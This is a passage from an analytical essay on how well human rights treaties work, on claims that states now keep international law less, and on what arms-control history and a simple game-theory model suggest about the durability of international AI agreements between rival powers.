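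CIRIGHTS, the successor to CIRI, covers later years. Skip Mark, a political scientist at the University of Rhode Island who works with the data, said in 2024 that global respect for rights "has declined over the past decade", according to JURIST's *Human rights deteriorated globally in 2024, watchdog reports* (2024). The University of Rhode Island's *URI-based report sheds light on human rights abuses worldwide* (2024) says that about 80 per cent of countries uphold protection from disappearance and atrocity, while freedom from torture and the right to a fair trial are among the least respected rights. This difference is another reason not to infer how common torture is from the number of massacres.

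Mark finds the decline striking because organisations and technology for documenting abuse have grown so much. By Fariss's argument, better documentation would itself make the scores look worse. But V-Dem recorded broad improvement in the 1990s, when monitors were already becoming stricter, and broad decline after 2015. Steadily stricter monitoring cannot easily explain an improvement followed by a decline, so at least part of the recent deterioration is probably real.

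The bias in the raw scores may soon reverse. If researchers keep using the State Department's reports after the 2025 cuts, some governments will appear to have improved because the reports leave out their abuses.

### Did human rights treaties ever change behaviour?

States' compliance with a treaty is weak evidence of its effect because of selection bias: states that already meet a treaty's terms may be more likely to join it. Suppose ten governments hold fair trials and ten do not. Eight of the first group and two of the second then join a treaty on fair trials. Even if no government changes its practices, 80 per cent of members will hold fair trials, compared with 20 per cent of non-members, and the treaty will appear effective.

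The bias can also work the other way. If governments with bad records join to quieten their critics, members will look worse than non-members even if the treaty does some good. Researchers try to deal with this by comparing the same country before and after it joins, and by allowing for wars, wealth and democracy. But they cannot observe a government's intentions. A reforming president who signs a treaty and closes the torture cells in the same year might have closed them without the treaty.

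*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the law professor Oona Hathaway, was one of the first large statistical tests of that question. It covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better ratings, but the worst offenders were about as likely to have ratified them as countries with clean records. Of the countries with the most recorded genocide, 47 per cent had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 50 per cent of those with none. For torture, the share was roughly 40 per cent in both groups.

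After allowing for other influences, Hathaway found no treaty whose members reliably behaved better than expected, and for several treaties they behaved worse. Full democracies were an exception, with better practices after ratification. She argues that governments get credit for signing while hardly anyone checks what they do afterwards, so signing may relieve the pressure for real change. She contrasts this with an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad, where compliance is easy to observe and accepting the rule does seem to affect what governments do.

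Hathaway warned that the results might reflect which countries choose to join, or better information about abuses in countries that have joined. Fariss's later work makes the second possibility more plausible. The annual reports became stricter as more countries joined the UN Convention against Torture, so members could look worse even if no government had changed its behaviour. By Fariss's corrected scores, countries that had ratified the convention treated people better than those that had not. This weakens Hathaway's most surprising finding, but it does not prove that the convention caused the better treatment, since countries that already treated people better may have been more likely to join.

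In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons makes the best-known case that treaties do work. She looks mainly at people inside the country, whereas the boomerang and spiral models rely heavily on pressure from abroad. A ratified treaty can put a subject on the national legislature's agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court and give campaigners a public promise to hold the government to. Using statistics and case studies, she finds that ratification improves practice on average in civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and freedom from torture in detention.

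The gains are greatest in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. This fits Simmons's explanation, because people in a stable democracy usually have other ways to defend their rights, and people in a stable autocracy cannot safely sue or organise. In the countries in between, a treaty can make a difference because citizens lack some rights but have some freedom to demand them. Simmons also points out that governments fight over ratification, which would be odd if treaties had no effect.

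Governments created human rights law to stop the most extreme abusers, but earlier studies had found that treaties worked mainly in democracies. *Justice Lost* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007) examines whether repressive rulers simply need more time for the law to influence them. It finds little evidence that they do, since the most repressive governments mostly failed to improve even many years after ratifying. Hathaway, Simmons, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui disagree about a good deal, but none of them gives much reason to expect a treaty on its own to restrain an entrenched dictatorship.

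### Treaties in other fields

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues asked the same question about treaties of every kind in a review published in 2022. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they screened about 24,000 records and ended up with research on 53 treaties. They put the studies' results on a common scale and pooled them. Poirier and Hoffman summarized the findings in a policy brief titled *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, the sea and security mostly failed to produce the intended results, while treaties on trade and finance consistently produced them.

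The review also compared the treaties' designs. Of the features negotiators control, only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty body, seemed likely to help. Poirier and Hoffman report that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no visible difference. This is discouraging for human rights law, which relies mostly on such procedures.

The conclusion that treaties do not work is too strong. The review's 224 studies covered only 53 of the many thousands of treaties, and researchers tend to study treaties that are famous or easy to measure. Trade is one of the easiest subjects to measure because customs officials record it, while abuses such as secret prisons are hidden. Selection bias also affects the finding on enforcement, since governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep. Comparing members with non-members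 misses any effect a treaty has on both groups. Hathaway raised this possibility for human rights treaties. If a treaty makes torture more shameful for all governments, the two groups improve together and the comparison shows no effect.

### Do states keep their treaties less than they used to?

Showing that compliance with international law has fallen would require reliable figures for both the past and the present, and there have never been any for international law as a whole. The most famous statement on the subject is the American lawyer Louis Henkin's impression, published in 1979, that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", almost all of the time. Hathaway noted in 2002 that few people had tried to check this, and quoted another lawyer's complaint that in many areas there were no systematic studies.

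Withdrawals are easier to count, because the United Nations publishes when each state joins or leaves the treaties deposited with it. But a simple total would give leaving the climate convention the same weight as leaving a minor commodity agreement. The recent American withdrawals cover only one government over a short period, and they include exits from organisations as well as treaties.

Treaty withdrawals are a poor measure of whether human rights are getting worse. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no exit clause, and when North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving, the UN continued to treat it as a party. Governments that have increased censorship and torture over the past decade have mostly done so while remaining in the treaties that forbid these abuses.

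The number of new multilateral treaties in each decade is another possible measure. A fall could mean that governments have lost interest in binding promises. It could equally mean that the obvious subjects already have treaties, or that governments now prefer to amend old ones or sign non-binding agreements. States are still adopting new treaties, including the cybercrime convention, one on marine life in the high seas in 2023 and one on pandemics in 2025. The count also does not measure whether governments obey the treaties they make.

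Compliance with court judgments seems easier to measure, because a court specifies exactly what a state must do. The Council of Europe publishes yearly figures on how many judgments of the European Court of Human Rights governments have carried out and how many are pending. But these figures count cases equally, although one pending case may require a small payment and another a rebuilt prison system. The International Court of Justice decides so few disputes that two or three defiant governments could greatly change its compliance rate. It also hears only disputes between states that consent, so its record does not show how states in general would respond to a court order.

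### Which claims of decline the data support

The best-supported claim is that civil liberties, especially freedom of expression, have weakened in many countries since about 2012. Torture has probably also increased since 2015, though the evidence for this relies more on expert judgement. Neither finding means that human rights have returned to their 1970s level. V-Dem's comparison with 1978 is about democracy, weighted by population, and governments appear to have carried out mass killings more often in the 1970s than they do now.

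A loss of influence is harder to show for human rights treaties, because most studies found that they had little influence to begin with in the countries with the worst records. If treaties are losing influence, the loss should appear first in the countries between democracy and dictatorship, where Simmons found the largest gains. Her explanation for those gains depends on people being able to organise, publish and go to court, and Nord and colleagues find that repression of civil society organisations worsened in 39 countries between 2015 and 2025. Repeating her study with data from those years would show whether treaties still help in partly democratic countries.

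States in general may break their treaties more often than they used to, but the figures do not establish this. Writers who claim it rely on prominent cases such as Ukraine, Iran and the unpaid UN dues. Those cases show what some powerful governments are now willing to do, but very little about the thousands of agreements on aviation, post, tax and trade that officials apply every day.

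## Would weaker human rights law make AI agreements weaker too?

Governments break human rights treaties, often with few consequences. A simple argument against an AI treaty is that they would break it too, because it would belong to the same body of law and would also have no world police force to enforce it.

The first step is sound, since Hathaway and later researchers found that breaches of human rights treaties were common. But the conclusion follows only if governments keep or break both kinds of treaty for the same reasons. A government might ignore a promise about its own prisoners and still keep a promise to limit AI development, because breaking the second would start a race with its rival. A simple model can show how much of an AI agreement's strength would come from law and how much from fear of that race.

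### Two AI powers that keep meeting

Suppose two countries lead the world in AI. In each period, each country either holds back its most advanced work or races ahead. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If one cheats by racing while the other holds back, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. These numbers are invented to illustrate a situation in which cheating is tempting, but both countries are worse off if they race than if they hold back.

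If the two countries met only once, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and political scientists often use a repeated version of it to study security agreements. Repetition helps sustain cooperation because each side can punish a breach later. Suppose that once either country breaches the agreement, both race from then on.

Let d be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. If d is 0.5, a gain next period counts for half as much as the same gain now. A government that keeps the agreement gets

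3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

A government that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period:

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Restraint holds if its total is at least as large as the total from cheating. Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. For example, when d is 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. When d is 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the agreement fails.

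The calculation so far does not involve law. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning each party keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer.

Law can be added as an extra cost of breaking a promise. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that governments weigh the gains from a breach against direct sanctions and damage to their reputation. In Guzman's theory, as Brewster explains it, states use law to put up their reputation as collateral. Let L be the one-off cost of breaking a legal promise. The cheat now gets 5 − L in the first period, and the condition for restraint becomes 3 ≥ (5 − L)(1 − d) + d. Solving for d gives

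d ≥ (2 − L)/(4 − L).

If L is 1, the threshold falls from a half to a third.

In this model, the decline of international law is a fall in L. If L drops from 1 to 0, two governments with a d of 0.4 will break an agreement they would otherwise have kept. Governments with a d above 0.5 will keep it anyway, and those with a d below a third would have broken it even under stronger law. The decline therefore matters for governments in between, though nobody knows how many real governments are in that range. One power's loss of respect for law is enough to end the agreement, because the other has no reason to hold back if it expects to be cheated.

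### Hidden cheating and lasting leads

A government may be able to hide an AI project for some time. Suppose that L is 0 and that cheating goes unseen for three periods. The cheat then gets 5 three times before the race begins:

5 + 5d + 5d² + d³/(1 − d).

Comparing this with 3/(1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d³, so d³ must be at least 0.5, which means d must be at least about 0.79. Many governments that would keep an agreement with quick detection would break this one.

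Stronger law does little to repair the damage. The table shows how large d has to be for restraint to hold. It assumes that a party that cheats incurs the legal penalty in the period when its rival finds out, just before the race begins.

| Periods of cheating before the rival responds | Threshold with no legal cost | Threshold with a legal cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
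| 3 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The legal penalty makes a large difference when cheating is detected immediately, but almost none when detection takes three periods, because by then the cheater has collected three large payoffs and the penalty comes late. In this model, better verification (the ways parties check on each other) would therefore help an agreement whose violations are slow to detect more than greater respect for law would.

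Retaliation also loses its force if the first breach might win the contest. Suppose the cheat has a probability p of gaining a lasting lead, which gives it 5 in every later period. If it fails to gain the lead, both sides race and it gets 1 per period as before. Its average payoff in each later period is 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. With L at 0 and immediate detection, restraint holds if 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d(1 + 4p), which gives

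d ≥ 0.5/(1 − p).

A 25 per cent chance of a lasting lead raises the threshold to 0.67, and a 40 per cent chance raises it to 0.83. At 50 per cent the threshold is 1, so no government that values the future even slightly less than the present will hold back. A government that cheats can then expect an average payoff of 3 in every later period, the same as it would get from restraint, so the threat of a race no longer deters it.

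At that point only the legal cost could stop a breach, and L would have to be at least 2 to cancel the cheat's extra gain in the first period. If p were 0.6 and d were 0.9, L would have to be at least 5.6. Law would therefore have to be strongest when nothing else could stop a breach. This is a serious problem for agreements on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks) if governments believe that whoever builds it first will stay ahead.

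### What the model leaves out

The payoffs could be different from these. If racing might cause a disaster that harms both countries, mutual racing is worth less than 1. Reducing its payoff to 0 lowers the basic threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. A danger to the country that cheats would matter even more, because if it cut the payoff from cheating below 3, neither country would want to cheat. Governments' beliefs about the dangers of AI could therefore matter as much as their views of international law.

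The model also shows only that restraint can last, not how it starts. If each government expects the other to race, both will race, however patient they are. The permanent punishment is unrealistic too, because one false alarm would end a useful agreement for ever. Real governments can suspend an agreement and later resume it, which makes mistakes less damaging but also makes cheating less risky.

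Real AI powers are also unequal. A country that expects to win a race has less to gain from restraint than one that expects to lose, and governments may not fully control the companies developing AI. More than two countries may also be involved. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a response to Guzman's book, notes that reciprocity and retaliation work less well in treaties with many parties. A country that resumes racing to punish one cheat also endangers the members that kept their word. Each member may also hope that another will do the punishing.

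### Promises that nobody can answer in kind

A human rights treaty gives a government a different choice. Suppose a government gets 3 per period if it gives its critics fair trials and 4 if it jails them without trial, whatever other governments do to their own citizens. The others cannot reduce its payoff to 1 by jailing their own critics. By breaking its promise for good, the government gains an extra

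1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d).

A one-off cost L has to be at least this large to prevent the breach, which means at least 2 if d is 0.5 and at least 10 if d is 0.9. Caring about the future makes this government more likely to break its promise, because it values the many years without troublesome critics, whereas in the AI game it makes restraint easier. The calculation also helps explain why outside pressure on human rights has to be persistent, since a cost of 1 in every period would deter this government but a single round of condemnation would not.

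Governments could punish abuses in other ways, but they rarely do. Hathaway notes that human rights were a significant motive in fewer than 25 of 119 cases of economic sanctions between 1914 and 1990.

States have found partial substitutes for retaliation. In *Rewarding in International Human Rights Law?*, McInerney-Lankford cites fines within the European Union and political pressure from European governments on states that ignore judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. These European systems are unusually strong.

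Broken human rights treaties are therefore reasonable evidence that the legal consequences of breaching such treaties are often minor. We can learn very little from them about how quickly an AI power would detect cheating, how much it would fear a race, or how much its government cares about the future. Judging by the model, an AI agreement would depend heavily on all three.

This reasoning does not cover every agreement on AI. If governments promised not to use AI to track dissidents at home, a breach in one country would give the others no reason to retaliate in kind, so the promise would be as hard to enforce as a promise of fair trials. The reasoning fits a limit on AI in weapons better, because each side's restraint protects the other. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (Dalton, 2026) recommends treating AI as a set of separate cooperation problems, each with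 its own rules, and starting with armed conflict. Separate agreements would make a dispute over surveillance less likely to end a limit on weapons.

### Does distrust spread between fields?

The main objection to this reasoning is that L may not be separate for each field. If a government has one reputation for keeping its word, breaking a human rights treaty makes all its other promises less credible. Hathaway and Patrick similarly argue that if states return to using force freely, trust will dissolve and countries will avoid long-term commitments because a partner could later become an adversary.

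Ingrid Wuerth's *International Law in the Post-Human Rights Era* (2017) argues in detail that widespread breaches of human rights law can weaken other international law. It borrows the "broken windows" theory of crime, which holds that visible disorder encourages more serious offences by suggesting that nobody is in charge. When many states break human rights law, some states may decide that a good reputation is no longer worth the effort. All states then need more monitoring before they can trust a new agreement, and some agreements are no longer worth making. Widespread unpunished breaches also suggest that governments are unwilling to punish breaches of any kind.

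Wuerth, a law professor, concludes that international law should concentrate on peace and security and leave human rights largely to national and regional law and to non-binding commitments. On this view, making less of human rights law binding could help an AI treaty. But it would give up whatever protection human rights treaties provide in partly democratic countries, where Simmons found the largest gains, for an uncertain benefit elsewhere. Torture has also been common for decades in countries that kept many of their other agreements, so if violating human rights law does weaken other agreements, the effect is limited.

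Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that almost every state has several reputations rather than one, so a state might be trusted on trade and distrusted on the environment. *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation* reports the related view that reputation matters most in trade and security and least in human rights and the environment, because allies and trading partners do not want a quarrel over rights to damage more important business. Blandford finds that states that broke security commitments have faced hostile alliances, rearmament by their rivals and a loss of informal cooperation. If reputation does matter more in security than in human rights, L could be higher for an AI security agreement than for a human rights treaty.

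Wuerth replies that if reputation stays within one field, it cannot be an important reason why states comply with a wide range of agreements. This is a fair point against general claims about reputation, but a reputation confined to security could still protect an AI agreement. Wuerth accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023), a later working paper on treaty withdrawal, gives a partial answer. It uses UN records to study what happens after one state leaves a treaty while others stay. The paper covers 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 and concentrates on 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave. For each case, it compares the remaining members with similar countries outside the treaty, counting how many other treaties each group then joined that already included the departing state.

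In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties than the comparison would predict. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this meant about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. The effect was larger when a major power left. Countries outside the treaty did not noticeably change their behaviour, although they also knew about the exit. This suggests that governments react mainly to broken commitments that involved them, and less to a general reputation for unreliability.

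Exits from security and economic treaties reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment, but exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a weaker effect on security and economic cooperation. There were also signs that security and economic cooperation had begun to fall before those exits, so something else may have caused part of the decline. The argument against AI treaties relies on damage spreading from human rights to security, which is therefore one of the less well-supported effects.

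However, Schmidt studied lawful exits, and governments may react more strongly to a breach. Only nine of the first exits were from security treaties, and the data end in 2010. A fall in ratifications also does not show that governments trusted a country that left a treaty less to keep its existing ones. The findings are mildly discouraging for the United States and China, because China belongs to both the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement, which the United States left.

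In a survey experiment, *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) asked 1,098 Americans to imagine that South Korea had signed a treaty on the humane treatment of prisoners of war. Some read that it had kept the treaty, and others that it had broken it by mistreating captured North Koreans. Those told of the breach thought South Korea 23 percentage points less likely to keep a new treaty on protecting historical monuments in war.

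Among people told of the breach, distrust weakened as the subject changed. Their confidence was about 5 points higher for the monuments treaty than for a new treaty on prisoners, and another 10 points higher for a treaty on tariffs. A parallel survey asked 1,000 South Koreans what they thought Americans would believe. They expected the damage to be about as great for tariffs as for monuments, so they overestimated how far it would spread. This overestimate could make a breach less likely, because legal damage deters a government only to the extent that the government or its voters expect it.

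The experiment is an imperfect guide to AI agreements because it asked ordinary people about a close ally, while an agreement between the United States and China would depend on officials who already suspect each other. Americans might be much less willing to treat a Chinese breach as an isolated lapse. People may also simply expect countries to keep tariff agreements more reliably than agreements about war, although the written answers suggested that many respondents saw the subjects as separate.

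### Shared institutions and contempt for law

Weakness can also spread through institutions that serve several fields. Hathaway and Patrick worry that ad hoc coalitions could weaken older international bodies whose permanent technical staff are needed over the long term. The Loop's *US withdrawal from major environmental international organisations weakens its credibility* warns that other countries could lose American data on forests, the atmosphere and earthquakes.

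An AI agreement would need its own specialists, and cuts to human rights investigators would not directly remove them. But it might also rely on existing diplomatic channels, lawyers and international staff. In the model, losing that expertise would make cheating harder to detect, which can matter more than a fall in L.

Leaders who dismiss one part of the law may also come to dismiss the rest. Part of L comes from opposition at home, from a government's own lawyers, courts and legislators. If a president removes the officials who object to breaking human rights treaties, they will not be there to object to breaking an AI treaty. Contempt for the law seems more likely to spread this way than through foreign opinion, because it does not depend on what other governments conclude.

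*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, by Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, argues that a leader's domestic choices can shape their reputation abroad, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. The paper is about how leaders are expected to behave in an international crisis, so it is only indirect evidence about treaties.

Sikkink thinks the recent American exits show other countries that the United States is an unreliable partner. United Nations University (2026) similarly lists damage to a state's reputation among the drawbacks of leaving an international organisation, though it finds that states have not carried out most of their threats to leave. But Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, finds that public support for international cooperation remains largely intact after an American exit, and thinks a cascade of further withdrawals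 is unlikely.

### What American intelligence analysts expected

The US National Intelligence Council's *The Future of International Norms*, which looks about ten years ahead, places human rights norms among those under most stress. The Council still expects the major powers to uphold norms in areas that benefit them all, even as they compete more. Its examples for the United States and China include preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, containing a conflict between India and Pakistan, and avoiding collisions in space.

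The National Intelligence Council does not include AI among these examples, but it expects disagreement over basic principles to make cooperation on the risks of AI and biotechnology harder. It also thinks states will increasingly choose which norms to follow. It cites scholars who argue that a norm is more likely to decay because other governments fail to condemn a breach than because of the breach itself. Their argument gives some support to the fear that tolerance of lawbreaking can spread.

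The paper is a forecast by analysts, not a test, and it does not represent official American policy. Part of it already looks too hopeful. It named containing disease outbreaks as another shared interest of the United States and China, but the United States has since left the World Health Organization. Even when governments share an interest, one of them may not recognise it or fund the institution that serves it.

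The National Intelligence Council also warns that new technologies not covered by agreed norms could make governments more uncertain and more likely to act pre-emptively. In the model, this danger would lower the payoff from mutual racing. Two governments that took the danger seriously would have a stronger reason to keep an AI agreement, even if neither had much respect for human rights law.

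## What does the record of arms control and other technology treaties show?

Rival powers have agreed to limit dangerous technologies several times in the past century, often while deeply distrusting one another. The repeated game in the previous section suggests that such agreements last when the parties can detect cheating quickly and nobody can win by cheating first. The record mostly fits this pattern, but some governments abandoned agreements that the other side was keeping.

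### A cap on battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan went on building battleships at great expense. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many of these ships and, with a few exceptions, to build no new ones for ten years. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

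Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that the naval deal became possible only when political incentives changed. The case for stopping the arms race had been just as good four years earlier, but by the time of the deal Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

The treaty had no inspectors, but members told one another the dimensions of their new ships, and foreigners could watch the shipyards during the years it took to build a battleship. Members kept to the battleship limits fairly well, though Japan and Italy built some cruisers above the permitted size. Members also competed to build more cruisers, because the treaty did not limit their number until another treaty did so in 1930. Japan's navy resented its smaller share. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years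 later. Japan then built the largest battleships in the world and concealed their size from American intelligence, so watching shipyards was not always a reliable check.

### Keeping nuclear weapons to a few

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gives its members unequal duties. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Other members promised never to acquire any, and accepted checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. About 190 states have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons. North Korea joined but cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as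 25 might have them by the 1970s.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) attributes much of this success to the great powers, which protected states that did without the bomb and threatened states that sought it. It also argues that norms matter, since few countries have built nuclear weapons even as doing so has become easier. The treaty required much less of the great powers themselves. It let them keep their arsenals, and a tenth nuclear state would change the balance of power far less than the first did.

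Members review the treaty about every five years. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, never put the text to a decision, and afterwards called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

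The failure changed nobody's legal duties, and members continued to express support for the treaty. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that all three conferences broke down over a single regional dispute, and thinks future ones should not focus on such disputes. But the quarrel over Iran also concerns the treaty's basic bargain. Two nuclear-armed states had bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons. Other members responded that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Governments deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice both the bombing and the board's finding.

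### The Iran deal: kept by one side, abandoned by the other

In 2015 Iran reached a narrower agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level, most of them for ten to fifteen years, and the other countries lifted sanctions. IAEA inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal and Leicht calls it a treaty, but the American government treated it as a non-binding political commitment.

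The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump withdrew in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when the deal allowed 3.67 per cent.

Verification worked in this case, but it can only show whether the other side is complying. The agreement still failed because a new president did not want it. Treaty status might have made leaving harder, but probably not by much, since the same president later left treaties too.

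### One ban without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. An anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

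In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspectors would miss cheating, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Governments could easily raise both objections to inspecting AI developers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last of them, in the United States, in July 2023. They also visit private chemical plants around the world. But investigators found that Syria's forces kept using chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013, and Britain blames Russia for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Members can demand an inspection of a suspicious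 site at short notice, but none has ever done so. Inspectors are evidently better at confirming the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones.

### Counting missiles, from 1972 to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their long-range nuclear forces in 1972. One agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance mainly with satellites, and later treaties added inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country destroyed its missiles, almost 2,700 in total, while inspectors from the other watched.

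The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, after giving six months' notice, because it wanted to build defences against countries such as North Korea. It withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. The remaining treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals was New START, signed in 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to eighteen inspections a year.

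Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia said it was suspending its participation, although the treaty has no suspension clause, and it stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces, as Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine, and says Russia kept to the treaty's numerical limits. Without inspections or Russian data, the United States was less able to confirm this, because satellites can count missile silos much more easily than the warheads on each missile.

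In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. By January he was saying "If it expires, it expires", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Arab News' *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026) reports that Trump wanted a better treaty that included China. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) had warned that making China's participation a condition risked leaving no limits at all.

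So far it has. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva said that Washington was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons, according to the Russian outlet Vesti. In late September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have started "yesterday".

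On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), contains no limits, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it hopeful that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

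New START expired on its scheduled date, so its end involved no breach by the United States, and a decline in respect for law explains little of it. Russia had lost interest in the treaty because it wanted leverage over Ukraine, and the United States had lost interest because China's arsenal, which the treaty did not limit, was growing.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful treaty on any technology. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which were used mainly in refrigerators and aerosols. Richer countries cut production first and pay into a fund that helps poorer ones follow. Members may not trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave hesitant governments a reason to join. Every UN member now belongs, and production of the controlled substances has fallen by about 99 per cent.

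Governments report their own figures, but scientists can check the total because the chemicals end up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, and in 2019 they traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

Complying with the Montreal Protocol was cheap because chemical companies had developed replacements they could sell. The treaty also has an unusual procedure for keeping up with science. Members can speed up cuts to a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of richer countries and a majority of poorer ones, and the decision binds every member without new ratifications. Few governments would accept that procedure for weapons.

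### Law-abiding states that left the landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which mostly kill and injure civilians. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) notes that Russia, China and the United States never joined, while Russia's western neighbours gradually did. Poland had destroyed its whole stockpile by 2016, according to Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression*.

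After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" (JURIST, *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns*, 2025). The three Baltic states notified the UN on 27 June and left on 27 December, after the required six months' notice. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania plans to produce mines in cooperation with Finland (Brussels Signal, 2025).

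Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) objects that the withdrawals put civilians at risk unnecessarily. The withdrawals were nevertheless lawful, because the five states gave notice and waited the required period before leaving. Few would accuse these governments of contempt for international law. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not release a state at war until the war ends. It instead announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow.

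These governments' habit of obeying the law thus affected how they left the convention, but did not keep them in it. The convention gave them no protection from Russia, which had never promised to give up its own mines. An AI agreement that left out a dangerous rival would put its members in the same position, even if they had signed it sincerely.

### Have great powers ever given up a weapon they could not replace?

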